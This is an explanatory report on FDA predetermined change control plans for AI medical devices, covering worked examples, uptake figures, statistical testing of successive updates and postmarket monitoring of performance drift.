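Departing from the plan would generally make the device "adulterated" and "misbranded", legal terms for a product that breaks the rules on quality or labelling. Shipping such a device across state lines is illegal, and the FDA can ask for seizure of the product or a court order against the company. But a manufacturer may skip a planned change, or send the FDA a normal submission for it instead.

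A manufacturer generally also needs the FDA's authorisation to alter the plan itself. The FDA authorises each plan for a particular version of the device. According to FDA staff, a manufacturer that makes a significant change outside the plan therefore has to include a plan in its submission for the changed device if it wants to keep using one.

### The patient monitor

The FDA's first worked example is intensive care software that analyses signals such as heart rhythm, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when a patient's condition starts to become unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain the model on more data to reduce false alarms.

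Under the plan, the new version must show a significant reduction in false alarms. Its sensitivity, the share of real episodes it detects, must stay within a non-inferiority margin of the original device's. A non-inferiority margin is the largest loss in performance, fixed in advance, that still counts as no worse. In the first scenario, the manufacturer follows the protocol and the new version meets both conditions. The manufacturer then updates the label, informs users and releases the version without a new submission.

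The FDA uses letters in place of numbers, so the figures here are invented. Suppose the original software detects 90% of episodes and the margin is two percentage points. A version with a true detection rate of 88.5% could pass a large enough test. Among 1,000 episodes, it would miss 115, compared with 100 for the original. This may still be a good trade if nurses had begun to ignore the monitor because of its constant false alarms. Under a plan, the FDA decides once, when it accepts the margin, how many more missed episodes are acceptable in exchange for fewer false alarms.

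In the second scenario, the manufacturer retrains the model and finds that its sensitivity and false alarm rate have not changed. However, the model can now predict instability before it begins, and the manufacturer wants to advertise this. The manufacturer needs to file a new submission because the plan included neither the claim nor any method for testing such predictions.

An early warning calls for different evidence, even though the software performs its original task as well as before. The old tests measure whether the alarm sounds when a patient is becoming unstable, but not how many minutes of warning the new version gives, how often the predicted crisis never comes, or whether doctors harm patients by treating them for it. Even without the new claim, a strict reading of the plan would not have allowed this version, because it did not reduce false alarms.

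### Where a plan has to stop

By law, every change under a plan must keep the device within its intended use. The FDA believes changes should generally also stay within the indications for use, meaning the specific conditions and patients for which it authorised the device. It allows some exceptions, such as naming an additional compatible device.

The FDA's other hypothetical examples show where it draws the line:

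| Device | Allowed under the plan | Needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Software that analyses skin lesions | Support for two more smartphones with suitable cameras | Support for a heat-sensing camera, or a version for patients to use themselves |
| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining for patients with a particular disorder, at some sites only | The same retraining with an unplanned reference standard |
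| Assistant for shoulder ultrasound | Better detection of abnormalities | A claim of better performance in a subgroup of children |
| Software that finds misplaced feeding tubes on X-rays | Higher sensitivity and support for more X-ray machines | Detection of collapsed lungs |
| Cancer-imaging system sold with a drug | Image processing that is 20% faster, with equivalent accuracy | Use in patients outside the intended population, or with a different drug dose |

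In the feeding-tube example, the manufacturer trains the new function on the same database of images, and it detects collapsed lungs as accurately as the original model detects misplaced tubes. The plan still doesn't cover the new function, because the planned tests were about tubes. It is less obvious why the ultrasound change falls outside its plan. The device was already for both adults and children, and the manufacturer only wants to state that it now works better for some of the children. The ventilator plan allowed a fairly similar change for one group of patients because the manufacturer had listed it. Whether the manufacturer listed a change in the plan can therefore matter as much as the size of the change.

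At the FDA webinar, a participant asked whether the maker of a device with conventional software could use a plan to switch to AI. MiRa Jacobs of the FDA said it would depend on the device. Her colleague Nicholas Petrick was more doubtful, because an AI version might need very different studies from those behind the original software. A plan works best when the manufacturer can reuse a test that the FDA already understands.

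Tests that involve patients raise a further difficulty because some studies of unapproved devices need the FDA's permission before they start. Aneesh Deoras, also of the FDA, thought that most tests under a plan would not need permission, and that a change risky enough to need it would probably be too significant for a plan.

The FDA may accept a change for a low-risk device but reject the same change for a high-risk one, and it considers some changes unsuitable for any plan. More thorough testing can support a broader plan. The guidance also applies to generative devices, but it has no specific recommendations for them.

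### Automatic updates and local versions

The FDA is willing to consider plans for automatic updates. It recommends that manufacturers limit what the software may change and discuss the plan with the agency before they submit anything. The FDA will weigh the benefits and risks of the particular device, along with the agency's own experience with such plans.

A limit on future changes is easiest to justify if the manufacturer can test every version it allows. Suppose the X-ray program gives each scan a score from 0 to 100 and raises an alert at 50 or above. The manufacturer could let the software move that cut-off between 45 and 55 as conditions change. If the cut-off must be a whole number, there are only 11 possible versions, and the manufacturer could test them all before release. If the software could instead adjust millions of values inside the model, nobody could test every possible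 version, and the plan would need an automatic test that reliably blocked bad ones.

Such a test needs correct answers to compare with the program's output. A hospital may not learn for days whether a patient had a collapsed lung, and sometimes it never does. If a radiologist's report is used as the correct answer, and the radiologist saw the program's alert before writing it, the program may learn to repeat its own mistakes. The FDA asks manufacturers whether they will automate any part of this reference standard, which is probably the hardest question on its list for automatic updates.

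Manufacturers have so far mostly used plans to move from one locked version to another. Healthcare Dive described the AI devices on the US market in December 2024 as locked. Price found that, as of early 2026, the FDA had authorised no device that changes its own parameters automatically, which suggests that no authorised plan had yet put automatic learning into use. The law permits plans for automatic learning, but a manufacturer proposing one would have to persuade the FDA without a precedent.

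Plans can also cover adapting a model to local conditions. The manufacturer must explain which conditions justify a different version, and the label must give users information about the version at their own site. In the FDA's ventilator example, the manufacturer retrains the model for patients with a particular disorder, checks its recommendations against patients' outcomes and adverse events, and installs the retrained model only at the relevant sites.

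The guidance sets no minimum number of cases for each site, although the FDA asks how the manufacturer will choose its sample size. A single hospital may have too few cases to test its own version precisely. A manufacturer could combine results from many sites, but that would test its local retraining method more than any single local version.

### How many devices have a plan

The number of AI medical devices has grown quickly. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) describes a study of the 950 that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Alshahrani counted 1,614 by June 2026. The total number of devices of all kinds, however, stayed at about 950 per quarter from 2016 to 2025, according to *FDA Regulation of Medical AI* (2026).

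Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026) identified 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 in their research letter, *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*. Only 43 of the devices (5.4%) had an authorised predetermined change control plan. The first of these plans dates from the third quarter of 2023.

The researchers also checked what the public could learn about each plan. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, gives the results:

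| Element | Share of plans with public information on it |
|---|---|
| List of changes | 90% |
| Modification Protocol | 83% |
| Plan for notifying users | 74% |
| Impact Assessment | 72% |
| All four | 72% |

These figures mean that a hospital comparing two products often can't find out how each manufacturer will test future versions, even though the FDA recommends that public summaries include this information. The figures cover only public documents, so the FDA may have had a complete file for the 28% of plans when it authorised them.

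Of the notification plans, 70% relied on changes to the label or instructions for use, 33% on messages in the software, 30% on direct correspondence and 18% on release notes. Some manufacturers combined methods. A radiologist who has used a program for two years is unlikely to reread its instructions, so a message on the screen would be far more useful.

### Why so few manufacturers use them

Dabek and colleagues say the low figure may be a missed opportunity to improve devices. They found that manufacturers with different levels of experience had obtained plans, so inexperience is a poor explanation, and they conclude that unidentified barriers remain. Several of these barriers may come from the rules themselves.

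Timing must account for part of the low share of devices with plans. The FDA published its final guidance in December 2024, near the end of the second of the study's three years, and many manufacturers would have designed their products and submissions before then. But Congress had already changed the law in 2022, and the 2023 draft guidance was very similar to the final version. If late guidance was the main obstacle, the share should rise clearly from 2026.

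The effort of getting a first plan authorised is another likely reason. A manufacturer whose device is already on the market must make a new submission covering the device and the plan together. FDA staff said that a special 510(k), a simpler procedure for changes to a manufacturer's own device, would suit changes to an existing plan but would often be difficult to use for a first one. The review can also take several rounds of edits before both sides agree on the text, according to one webinar participant who had been through it. The FDA can authorise a device after the manufacturer withdraws the plan, so a company in a hurry may drop its plan to get the product on sale, and the 5.4% would not include its attempt.

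Staff losses at the FDA may have made this harder. The agency's device centre had lost more than 20% of its staff by August 2025, according to an analysis by the news organisation ProPublica, cited by the FDA Group. Plans depend on early meetings and detailed discussion, so they could suffer more than routine reviews. However, the staff losses can't explain the low use of plans in 2023 and 2024.

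Many manufacturers may also have little to gain. A company that expects to retrain its model once in three years would have to write and defend a plan to avoid one 510(k) submission, while a company that makes a significant update every month could avoid 36. Manufacturers can already make minor changes without a new submission, so a plan helps only those that expect several significant changes and can describe them years ahead. If most AI devices rarely change in important ways, a low figure does not by itself mean the scheme has failed.

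Legal risk will also lead some companies to avoid submitting a plan for future changes. A plan gives the FDA a detailed list of promises, and breaking one can make the device illegal to sell. Without a plan, the manufacturer applies a vaguer rule, judging for itself whether a change is significant, and it may have a reasonable defence if the FDA later disagrees.

The most convincing explanation for the low use of these plans is that they offer small rewards and have high initial costs, which also fits the finding that inexperienced companies can succeed when they try. The FDA could reduce those costs by publishing model plans for common changes, such as adding a scanner or retraining on the same kind of image, so that manufacturers would not have to invent a protocol each time. Model plans would help less with automatic learning, where the tests themselves are the hard part.

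### Similar schemes abroad

Japan has run a comparable scheme, IDATEN, since 2020. Once the authorities confirm a manufacturer's plan for improving a device, the manufacturer can make the planned changes after notifying the authorities, without applying for another approval. The scheme is compatible with the Japanese regulator's preference for locked versions because each update can still be a fixed model.

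In 2023 the FDA, Health Canada and the UK's medicines and devices regulator published five principles for change plans in devices that use machine learning. Citeline's *FDA Publishes 5 PCCP Principles For ML Devices* presents them as a foundation for harmonising the rules. The principles do not authorise any particular change, so a manufacturer still needs a procedure in national law.

In August 2026, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national authorities, finalised a document on how regulators can adopt such plans and what manufacturers should put in them, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*. Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* notes that the document covers only software. If countries required the same contents, manufacturers could write one plan for all of them, but each regulator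 would still have to accept it. Until they do, American hospitals could receive the X-ray program's June version at once while hospitals elsewhere kept using the January version.

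## Testing each update before it replaces the last

Outsiders rarely see the tests that manufacturers run under a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). One exception is Fibresolve, software from the Californian company IMVARIA that examines chest CT scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. The FDA authorised version 1 with a plan for future changes. In July 2026, a team largely of IMVARIA staff published the test of version 2.

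### One update, 300 patients

Version 1 used only the CT scan. Version 2 adds a second model that also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity, which is the amount of air a person can blow out after a deep breath. The software combines the two models' outputs. If the patient's age, sex or forced vital capacity is missing, it uses version 1 instead.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions of the system on the same 300 patients from two US centres. Specialists had agreed on each diagnosis, and surgical tissue supported it in 94.7% of cases. Of the 300 patients, 83 had the disease.

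| Measure | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity: patients with the disease whom the software flagged | 34 of 83 (41.0%) | 37 of 83 (44.6%) | +3.6 (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity: other patients whom it correctly did not flag | 188 of 217 (86.6%) | 191 of 217 (88.0%) | +1.4 (−0.5 to +3.7) |

A non-inferiority test starts from the assumption that the new version is worse than the old one by more than the margin. The new version passes only if the data make that assumption implausible. The tester checks whether the worst loss in the confidence interval, which is the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well, is smaller than the margin. Here the margin was 10 points for each measure, and the worst losses in the intervals were 1.2 and 0.5 points, so version 2 passed easily.

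Both intervals include zero, so the test does not show that version 2 is better. The team describes the gains as modest and not statistically significant. The published figures imply that version 2 found four patients version 1 had missed, and missed one version 1 had found.

The result is this precise only because IMVARIA tested both versions on the same 300 people. The two versions' outputs matched for 290 of them, so chance differences in who was selected affected both versions almost equally. If IMVARIA had tested each version on a separate group of this size, the margin of error for the difference in sensitivity would have been about 15 points either way, and version 2 would have failed.

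Passing also does not show that the product is good enough, since version 2 still missed more than half of the patients with the disease. Both versions found only 11.8% of cases among patients whose lungs still worked well, the group whose disease is hardest to see. On the thin-slice scans the company intends the software for, version 2 found 23 of 40 cases and version 1 found 22.

For 29 of the 300 patients, forced vital capacity was missing and the software used version 1 in both arms of the comparison. Their results could not differ between the arms, which pulled the overall result slightly towards "no change". Among the other 271 patients, the figures were 32 of 75 cases for version 2 and 29 of 75 for version 1.

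The company had also validated version 1 on these 300 patients, which Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues list as a limitation. None of the patients was in the training data, so the comparison between the versions is fair. But if this group is unusual in some way, both results are off in the same direction, and testing a second version on the same group cannot reveal it. The records date from 2005 to 2018, so they also provide little evidence about performance on today's scanners and patients. The developers already knew how version 1 had done on this group when they worked on its successor. The risk from that knowledge is small for one update, but it would grow if versions 3, 4 and 5 were tested on the same 300 patients.

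### What a margin permits

IMVARIA fixed the 10-point margin in advance, in the protocol for its plan. It based the margin on the lower end of the confidence interval for version 1, which had a sensitivity of 41.0% and an interval from 31.0% to 51.7%. Oddly, this method allows an update a larger drop in performance when the manufacturer has measured its original product less precisely. A fall from 41% to 31% would mean missing about a quarter of the patients whom the software used to find.

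If the results had been reversed, with the old version finding 37 patients and the new one 34, the interval would have run from −9.1 to +1.2 and the new version would still have passed. But as another safeguard, the protocol required the update to meet the original targets of more than 30% sensitivity and more than 80% specificity.

A tighter margin would need far more patients. If two versions are equally good but disagree on 6% of patients with the disease, as these two did, the manufacturer must test them on roughly 40 patients with the disease to have an 80% chance of passing with a 10-point margin. With a 1-point margin, it needs about 3,700. Few companies could collect that many confirmed cases of a rare lung disease for each update, so a regulator that wants frequent updates will often have to accept wider margins than it would like. The FDA's guidance gives no standard margin. Chakraborty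 (2026), in *Beyond P-Values*, complains more generally that the guidance does not specify how to quantify safety over time.

Some manufacturers may be tempted to use a much weaker rule and release an update unless the test shows that it is worse. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) compares the two rules for an update that is truly 20 points worse, with a tolerance of 5 points and a standard error of 10. The manufacturer would release this update 56% of the time under the weak rule, but less than 0.1% of the time under a proper non-inferiority test. The weak rule is easier to pass with a small study, because small studies often fail to detect that an update is worse.

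The same problem affects tests in subgroups. A statistician who checks twenty subgroups normally requires stronger evidence of harm in each, to avoid false alarms. If the manufacturer releases every update that raises no alarm, this correction makes a harmful update more likely to be released. The Fibresolve protocol called for a check that version 2 was non-inferior in subgroups too, but the published paper gives formal results only for all patients together. For subgroups, it reports overlapping confidence intervals and describes the analysis as exploratory. This is closer to a failure to detect harm than to evidence that version 2 was no worse for any subgroup.

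### Small losses that add up

A manufacturer that updates its product monthly runs this kind of test again and again, and two separate problems then build up.

The margins add up if the manufacturer compares each version with the one before it. With a one-point margin, ten updates could take the X-ray program from 90 detected cases in 100 to 80, and every version would pass. Researchers who study drug trials call this bio-creep, which can happen when each new drug only has to be about as good as the last one. If the manufacturer compares every version with the original, using the same one-point margin, no version may be more than one point worse than the original.

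Test errors also add up, whichever version the updates are compared with. An update that is just bad enough to be unacceptable has a 5% chance of passing a test at the usual 5% level. If a manufacturer submits 20 such updates and tests each on new patients, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. To keep that chance near 5%, the manufacturer would have to run each test at a level of about 0.25%, which again requires more patients.

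### Which version to compare with

Congress dealt with part of this problem in section 515C(c), which bars versions changed under a plan from serving as predicates. If an X-ray program slips from finding 90 to finding 88 under its plan, a competitor entering the market still has to match the version that found 90.

The starting point can still move, because an updated version can serve as the new starting point once the FDA clears it in a later submission. Suppose the X-ray program slips to 88 within a two-point margin, and the manufacturer then obtains a new 510(k) to add a function. If the FDA authorises a new plan with the same margin, measured from the new version, the program could fall to 86 without breaking either plan. Reviewers of the new submission could object, but substantial equivalence has no fixed numerical limit, and the FDA does not intend to reassess the changes already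 made.

Section 515C(c) also governs only comparisons between devices in a 510(k). The plan determines the comparisons in the manufacturer's own tests, and the FDA asks for one with the original device and one with the most recent version. Using both is better than using either alone, but if the X-ray program improves from 90 to 95, later versions could still slide back to 90 in small steps. Each would be within the margin of the version before it, and none would be worse than the original.

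### A limit on errors over the whole series

*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) is the most thorough study of these rules. It treats approval as online hypothesis testing, in which the tester decides on each update in turn without knowing which updates will follow. The manufacturer may propose any change, including a harmful one, and the policy tests each proposal on newly collected patient data.

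In their simulations, an update was acceptable relative to an older version if it lost no more than 5 points of sensitivity or specificity and gained on at least one of them. A manufacturer can follow this rule and still make the product worse by alternating which measure it sacrifices. Suppose one update loses 2.5 points of sensitivity and gains 1.25 points of specificity, and the next does the reverse. Each update is acceptable, but together they leave the product 1.25 points worse on both measures.

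Feng and colleagues therefore count an approval as bad if the new version is unacceptable compared with *any* version approved before it. From this they define two ways to measure the errors of an approval policy:

- **Bad Approval Count (BAC)** is the expected number of bad approvals within a recent window, such as the last 15 time points.
- **Bad Approval and Benchmark Ratios (BABR)** tolerate occasional mistakes as long as the product keeps getting better. A benchmark is an approved version that has also passed a test for being better than the previous benchmark on every measure. One ratio divides the expected number of bad approvals by the expected value of one plus the number of new benchmarks. The other does the same for bad benchmarks, meaning those that are not really better.

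The ratios use benchmarks rather than approvals in the denominator because a manufacturer could inflate the number of approvals without limit by switching back and forth between two nearly identical models.

The policy keeps the BAC below a limit, set at 0.2 in the simulations, by treating that limit as an allowance for error. A test at the 2% level uses 0.02 of the allowance, so the policy could run ten such tests within one window. When a test drops out of the window, its 0.02 becomes available again. With an infinitely long window, none of the allowance would ever be restored, and eventually hardly any update could pass. The BABR policy also increases the allowance when an update becomes a new benchmark, with one new benchmark raising the total from 0.2 to 0.4.

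Each new version must pass a comparison with every approved version. The policy runs these comparisons in order, starting with the oldest version, and stops at the first failure. Because the order is fixed, the policy does not have to divide the budget among the comparisons.

The study compared these policies with simpler ones in several simulated histories, each repeated 50 times. The table gives sensitivity in percent; the results for specificity were almost the same.

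| Approval policy | Updates that slowly get worse: final version | Updates that improve, then fall and rise: final version | Large improvements every time: average over the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8 | 69.7 | 68.2 |
| Compare with the latest approved version | 71.5 | 80.1 | 77.1 |
| Compare with the original version | 77.9 | 74.9 | 77.9 |
| Limit the BAC | 77.8 | 79.9 | 75.3 |
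| Limit the BABR | 77.7 | 79.9 | 75.7 |

Comparing each update with the latest version led to bio-creep, a gradual decline across approved updates, when the manufacturer's proposals slowly got worse. About nine updates passed, and the product lost seven points. Comparing each update with the original version prevented this but failed in the next scenario, where the product first improved greatly. The original was by then so easy to beat that the policy approved good and bad updates alike, and quality rose and fell with the manufacturer's proposals. The policies with an error budget worked in both scenarios.

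The policies were slower to approve good updates, though. When every proposal was a large improvement, the program patients received was on average about two points less sensitive than it would have been under comparison with the latest version. But the policies also protect against a manufacturer that proposes bad updates, and that protection seems worth the lost sensitivity for a program that looks for collapsed lungs. The trade-off would be harder to defend for a product that is still poor and improving fast.

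Even these policies can't control errors forever without blocking too many improvements. Feng and colleagues suggest that human experts carry out a full review every couple of years and that an automatic policy handle the updates in between. US law does not currently require such a review for a device with a predetermined change control plan (PCCP).

### When the patients change

All these guarantees assume that future patients will resemble those in the current data. They can still largely hold if the population changes but the better version stays better. In one simulation, the performance of all versions rose and fell together, and the BAC policy still made almost no bad approvals.

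An update that passes its test can later prove worse than the version it replaced if the ranking of the versions changes. Suppose an X-ray model trained mainly on winter patients does better than the current version from December to February and worse for the rest of the year. A test in January would correctly find it better, but by summer the new model would be doing worse. When Feng and colleagues simulated proposals that were worse on average but looked better at certain times, the BAC policy ended with a sensitivity of 63.3%, compared with 77.3% for a product that was never updated. They recommend checking that the ranking is stable before using their policies, but a manufacturer can check this only for past data.

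In a follow-up paper, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, Feng (2020) runs several approval policies side by side instead of searching for one best policy. The policies range from approving every update immediately to never using the model. After each batch of patients with known outcomes, the method gives more weight to the policies that have done well. The software then uses a weighted mix of the approved versions. It can also abstain, in which case a doctor decides or the patient has another test, and each abstention incurs a fixed penalty.

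Abstention makes a guarantee possible. If conditions change by no more than a set amount at a time, the average loss stays below the loss from abstaining plus a margin. The guarantee is loose. In the simulations, the margin was 60% of the loss from abstaining, so the method guaranteed only that the average loss would be no more than 1.6 times that of sending every patient to a doctor.

The method did better in practice than this bound suggests. The best simple policy varied across four simulated settings, but the fuller version of Feng's method, which searched over 12 policies, matched or beat it in each. She also tested the method on ten years of intensive care records, where the task was to predict which patients would die in hospital. The loss of a model that was never updated rose from 0.08 to 0.10. Her method kept its average loss near 0.08, and blindly accepting each quarterly retraining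 did slightly better, at 0.075. Blind approval was safe there because conditions changed slowly, but nobody could have known in advance that they would.

A regulator would have difficulty accepting the method as it stands. It needs the correct answer for every patient in the monitoring data, and it tracks a single measure of loss, whereas a device has to satisfy several. The weights also change after each batch, so there is no fixed version to inspect. Its option to abstain is the part most worth borrowing. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) applies a similar idea to an AI system that judges one study after another while its procedure keeps changing. The system may reject a hypothesis, retain it or hand the study to a human expert.

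### Using the same test patients again

Testing on new patients is expensive, so manufacturers will want to reuse old test sets, as IMVARIA did. Each time they do, their developers learn a little about which changes pass on that set, even if they never look at the data.

Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) measured this risk in a simulation in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*. Four of the six researchers worked at the FDA. The simulated developer starts with the best possible model, so every change makes it worse, and tests 50 changes on the same 100 cases. The developer learns only whether each change was approved, and continues in whatever direction has just succeeded. When each change was given an ordinary test at the 10% significance level, at least one harmful change was approved in 75% of the runs. The researchers also tracked the model's AUC, which measures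 how well it ranks sick patients above healthy ones, from 0.5 for guesswork to 1 for a perfect ranking. By the end, the tests indicated that the AUC had risen by at least 0.02, when it had fallen by 0.025 on average.

Hiding the scores is therefore not enough, and the tester must also count every update the developer could have proposed. The developer can propose a different update after a pass than after a failure, so 15 rounds allow 32,767 different tests. Dividing a 10% error allowance equally among them leaves about 0.0003% for each, so many good updates would fail.

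Feng and colleagues make two changes that let more updates pass than equal division does. When an update passes, its share of the allowance goes to later tests. The developer can also commit in advance to a recipe for retraining, and the closer the real updates stay to it, the less the tester has to guard against. In a simulation with 800 test cases and 15 rounds, equal division approved two updates on average and the best new method approved 5.5. The final models had AUCs of 0.75 and 0.80, respectively. A PCCP already describes the retraining method, so a manufacturer could supply such a recipe with little extra work.

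Recent papers disagree about how much of this caution real developers need. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) applies the same basic approach to AI agents that improve themselves against a fixed benchmark, releasing only the decision and spreading the error allowance over all possible histories. But it acknowledges that reusing a benchmark often does less damage than the theoretical worst case. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) describes the best-known evidence. When researchers built new test sets for two heavily used image collections, accuracy fell by 3–15% on CIFAR-10 and 11–14% on ImageNet, mainly because the new images differed from the old ones rather than because of years of reuse.

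That evidence is less reassuring for medical devices. Those collections have thousands of test images and one main score, while the Fibresolve test had 83 patients with the disease and at least two measures that mattered. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) finds that the number of criteria can greatly affect how large a test set needs to be. With a single score, the test set is partly protected because developers respond mainly to clear improvements on the previous best. With several criteria there are many ways to be "best", so this protection weakens, and in some conditions the necessary size of the test set grows exponentially with the number of criteria. A test set for a device that has to meet targets for sensitivity, specificity and half a dozen patient groups is therefore in a much worse position than an image benchmark.

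These methods are also hard to use under a PCCP. They work only if the developers do not see detailed results, but under a PCCP the manufacturer runs the test itself, and the FDA recommends that the label describe the current version's performance after each update. A manufacturer could give the test set to an outside organisation that reports only whether an update passed, and use other patients to measure the performance stated on the label. The FDA could ask for this in any plan that tests more than a few updates on one set. Until it does, a manufacturer should at least state how often it has already tested on the same patients, as Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues did.

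The danger is greater if the manufacturer uses a language model to grade the outputs of candidate versions. The manufacturer can then test thousands of candidates cheaply and pick the one the grader scores highest, whether or not doctors would agree. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) points out that the FDA's guidance on plans sets no standard for validating such a grader. The paper proposes that the manufacturer document an independent clinical evaluation of any update chosen this way, even if an authorised plan already covers the change.

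## Monitoring and correcting systems in use

An update can pass every test and still fail in a hospital, because the patients change or because the test missed something. If the imaginary X-ray program slips from finding 90 of 100 collapsed lungs to finding 85, a hospital or the manufacturer has to notice a sign of trouble, confirm that performance has fallen and report it. Somebody with authority then has to decide what to do, and engineers have to correct the program or switch it off. Noticing and confirming the problem are unusually hard with AI, because a missed diagnosis doesn't look like a fault.

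### Inputs, outputs and outcomes

FDA researchers are developing tools to detect changes in a device's inputs, monitor its outputs and explain why its performance varies, according to the FDA's *Methods and Tools for Effective Postmarket Monitoring*.

Inputs are the easiest part of a system to monitor. Software can compare this month's X-rays with those from the original test, for example by patients' ages, make of scanner or image brightness. This doesn't require knowing the correct diagnoses, so a warning can come within days. But many changes in the inputs are harmless, and this kind of monitoring misses some serious problems. If doctors redefine a disease, the correct diagnoses change even though the images look the same.

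Outputs are nearly as easy to monitor, but they can change for several reasons. In the earlier example, the program raised 180 alerts per 1,000 patients when 100 of them had a collapsed lung, and 116 when only 20 did. A hospital that sees its alerts drop from 180 to 116 can't tell from the count whether the condition has become rarer or the program has begun to miss three-quarters of cases. A fall in sensitivity from 90% to 85% would lower the count only from 180 to 175, which is well within normal variation.

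To measure an AI system's sensitivity directly, a hospital needs patients whose true condition is known. The University of Maryland, which is working with the FDA on the problem, says there are no standardised tools or datasets for monitoring AI systems after deployment.

### Why a small fall takes a year to confirm

Suppose a hospital confirms five collapsed lungs a week and wants to check that the program still finds 90% of them. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of noticing a fall to 85%. The standard formula gives the number of confirmed cases it needs:

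n = [(1.645 × √(0.90 × 0.10) + 0.842 × √(0.85 × 0.15)) ÷ 0.05]² ≈ 252

The square roots describe how much results vary by chance at each detection rate. The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% chance. The 0.05 is the size of the fall. With about 250 cases, the hospital should raise the alarm if the program found 217 or fewer of them.

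At five cases a week, that takes 50 weeks. A program that had slipped to 85% at the start would meanwhile have missed about 38 patients, compared with the 25 that doctors would expect. The size of the fall makes a great difference to the wait:

| Sensitivity falls from 90% to | Confirmed cases needed | Time at five cases a week |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 69 | 14 weeks |
| 85% | 252 | 50 weeks |
| 88% | about 1,470 | more than 5 years |

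If the manufacturer updates the program every month, it will have released about eleven more versions before the hospital finishes testing the first one.

Hospitals can shorten the wait by pooling their results. If 200 hospitals of this size run the same version, they confirm 1,000 cases a week and can detect a general fall in sensitivity to 85% from less than two days of cases. Pooling does not help detect a local problem, however, because a five-point fall in sensitivity at one of the 200 hospitals lowers the combined figure by only 0.025 points.

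A hospital can look at its results before week 50, but if it repeats the same test every week, it will raise far more false alarms than it planned. A cumulative sum chart avoids this by keeping a running score. To detect a fall from 90% to 85%, the chart adds about 0.41 to the score for each missed case and subtracts about 0.06 for each detected case, never letting the score go below zero. The score tends to shrink while the program detects 90% of cases and to grow if it detects only 85%. The hospital investigates when the score passes a limit chosen in advance. A sudden collapse pushes the score over the limit quickly, but a small fall still takes many cases to detect.

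### Answers that are missing or distorted

All these figures assume that the hospital eventually learns about every collapsed lung, including the ones the program missed. In practice, doctors look harder at patients the program flagged, so the cases it missed are less likely to be discovered. If only one missed case in three is discovered, a program that finds 90% of cases will appear to find 96%, and one that finds 85% will appear to find 94%. A five-point fall will then look like a two-point fall, which takes far longer to detect.

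The remedy is to have radiologists re-read a random sample of the scans that the program did not flag. This takes a lot of work. If 100 in every 1,000 patients have a collapsed lung, radiologists would have to re-read about 82 unflagged scans to find one missed case, and about 2,050 for a full check of 250 cases.

For other devices, hospitals learn the correct answer too late to evaluate the version in use. A cancer that a screening program misses may not cause symptoms for a year or more, and by then the hospital may be using a different version.

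When doctors act on a program's prediction, they can also change the outcome it predicted. Suppose a sepsis program raises alerts for 100 patients, 50 of whom would develop sepsis without treatment. Doctors respond with early antibiotics and prevent 20 of those cases. The records then show 30 correct alerts and 70 false ones, so the program looks less accurate because doctors used its alerts to prevent sepsis. If the manufacturer retrains the program on those records, the new version may classify patients like those 20 as low risk and stop raising alerts for them.

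A hospital can get cleaner data by running the program silently for some patients, recording its predictions without showing them to anyone. This is easy to justify for a new version whose benefit is unproven, but much harder once doctors have good reason to think the alerts save lives.

### The sepsis alert of 2020

In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a sepsis alert from Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic health records. Finlayson and colleagues explain in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that the pandemic had changed who was in hospital, and the software was producing spurious alerts even though nobody had altered the model.

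Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, counted the same model's alerts at other hospitals. Around the time the first COVID-19 patients arrived, daily alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients in the hospitals fell by 35%, so alerts per patient more than doubled.

These counts measure only the software's outputs, not how many of the extra alerts were wrong. The remaining patients were sicker on average, so some of the extra alerts may have been useful. Michigan switched the software off without waiting to confirm a problem. This was sensible in this case because nurses and doctors were overwhelmed by alerts, they could recognise sepsis without the software, and the hospital could switch it back on later.

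The chain was short because one hospital controlled all of it. Epic had not put the alert through FDA review, and no regulator took part in the decision. Michigan also had no obligation to warn the other hospitals that used the model.

### What US manufacturers must report

The manufacturer of an authorised device must report to the FDA within 30 days of learning that the device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. The same deadline applies to a malfunction that would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury if it happened again. If quick action is needed to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm, the manufacturer has five working days. Hospitals must report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer, within ten working days.

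These rules work much better for a pump that stops than for a program that gradually misses more patients. A program with 90% sensitivity is expected to miss ten of every 100 collapsed lungs, so no single miss proves that anything has gone wrong. A fall to 85% could count as a malfunction, because the FDA's definition includes failure to meet performance specifications. But the reporting system collects individual events, and this malfunction appears only across many cases, so the manufacturer has nothing to report unless someone calculates the program's sensitivity.

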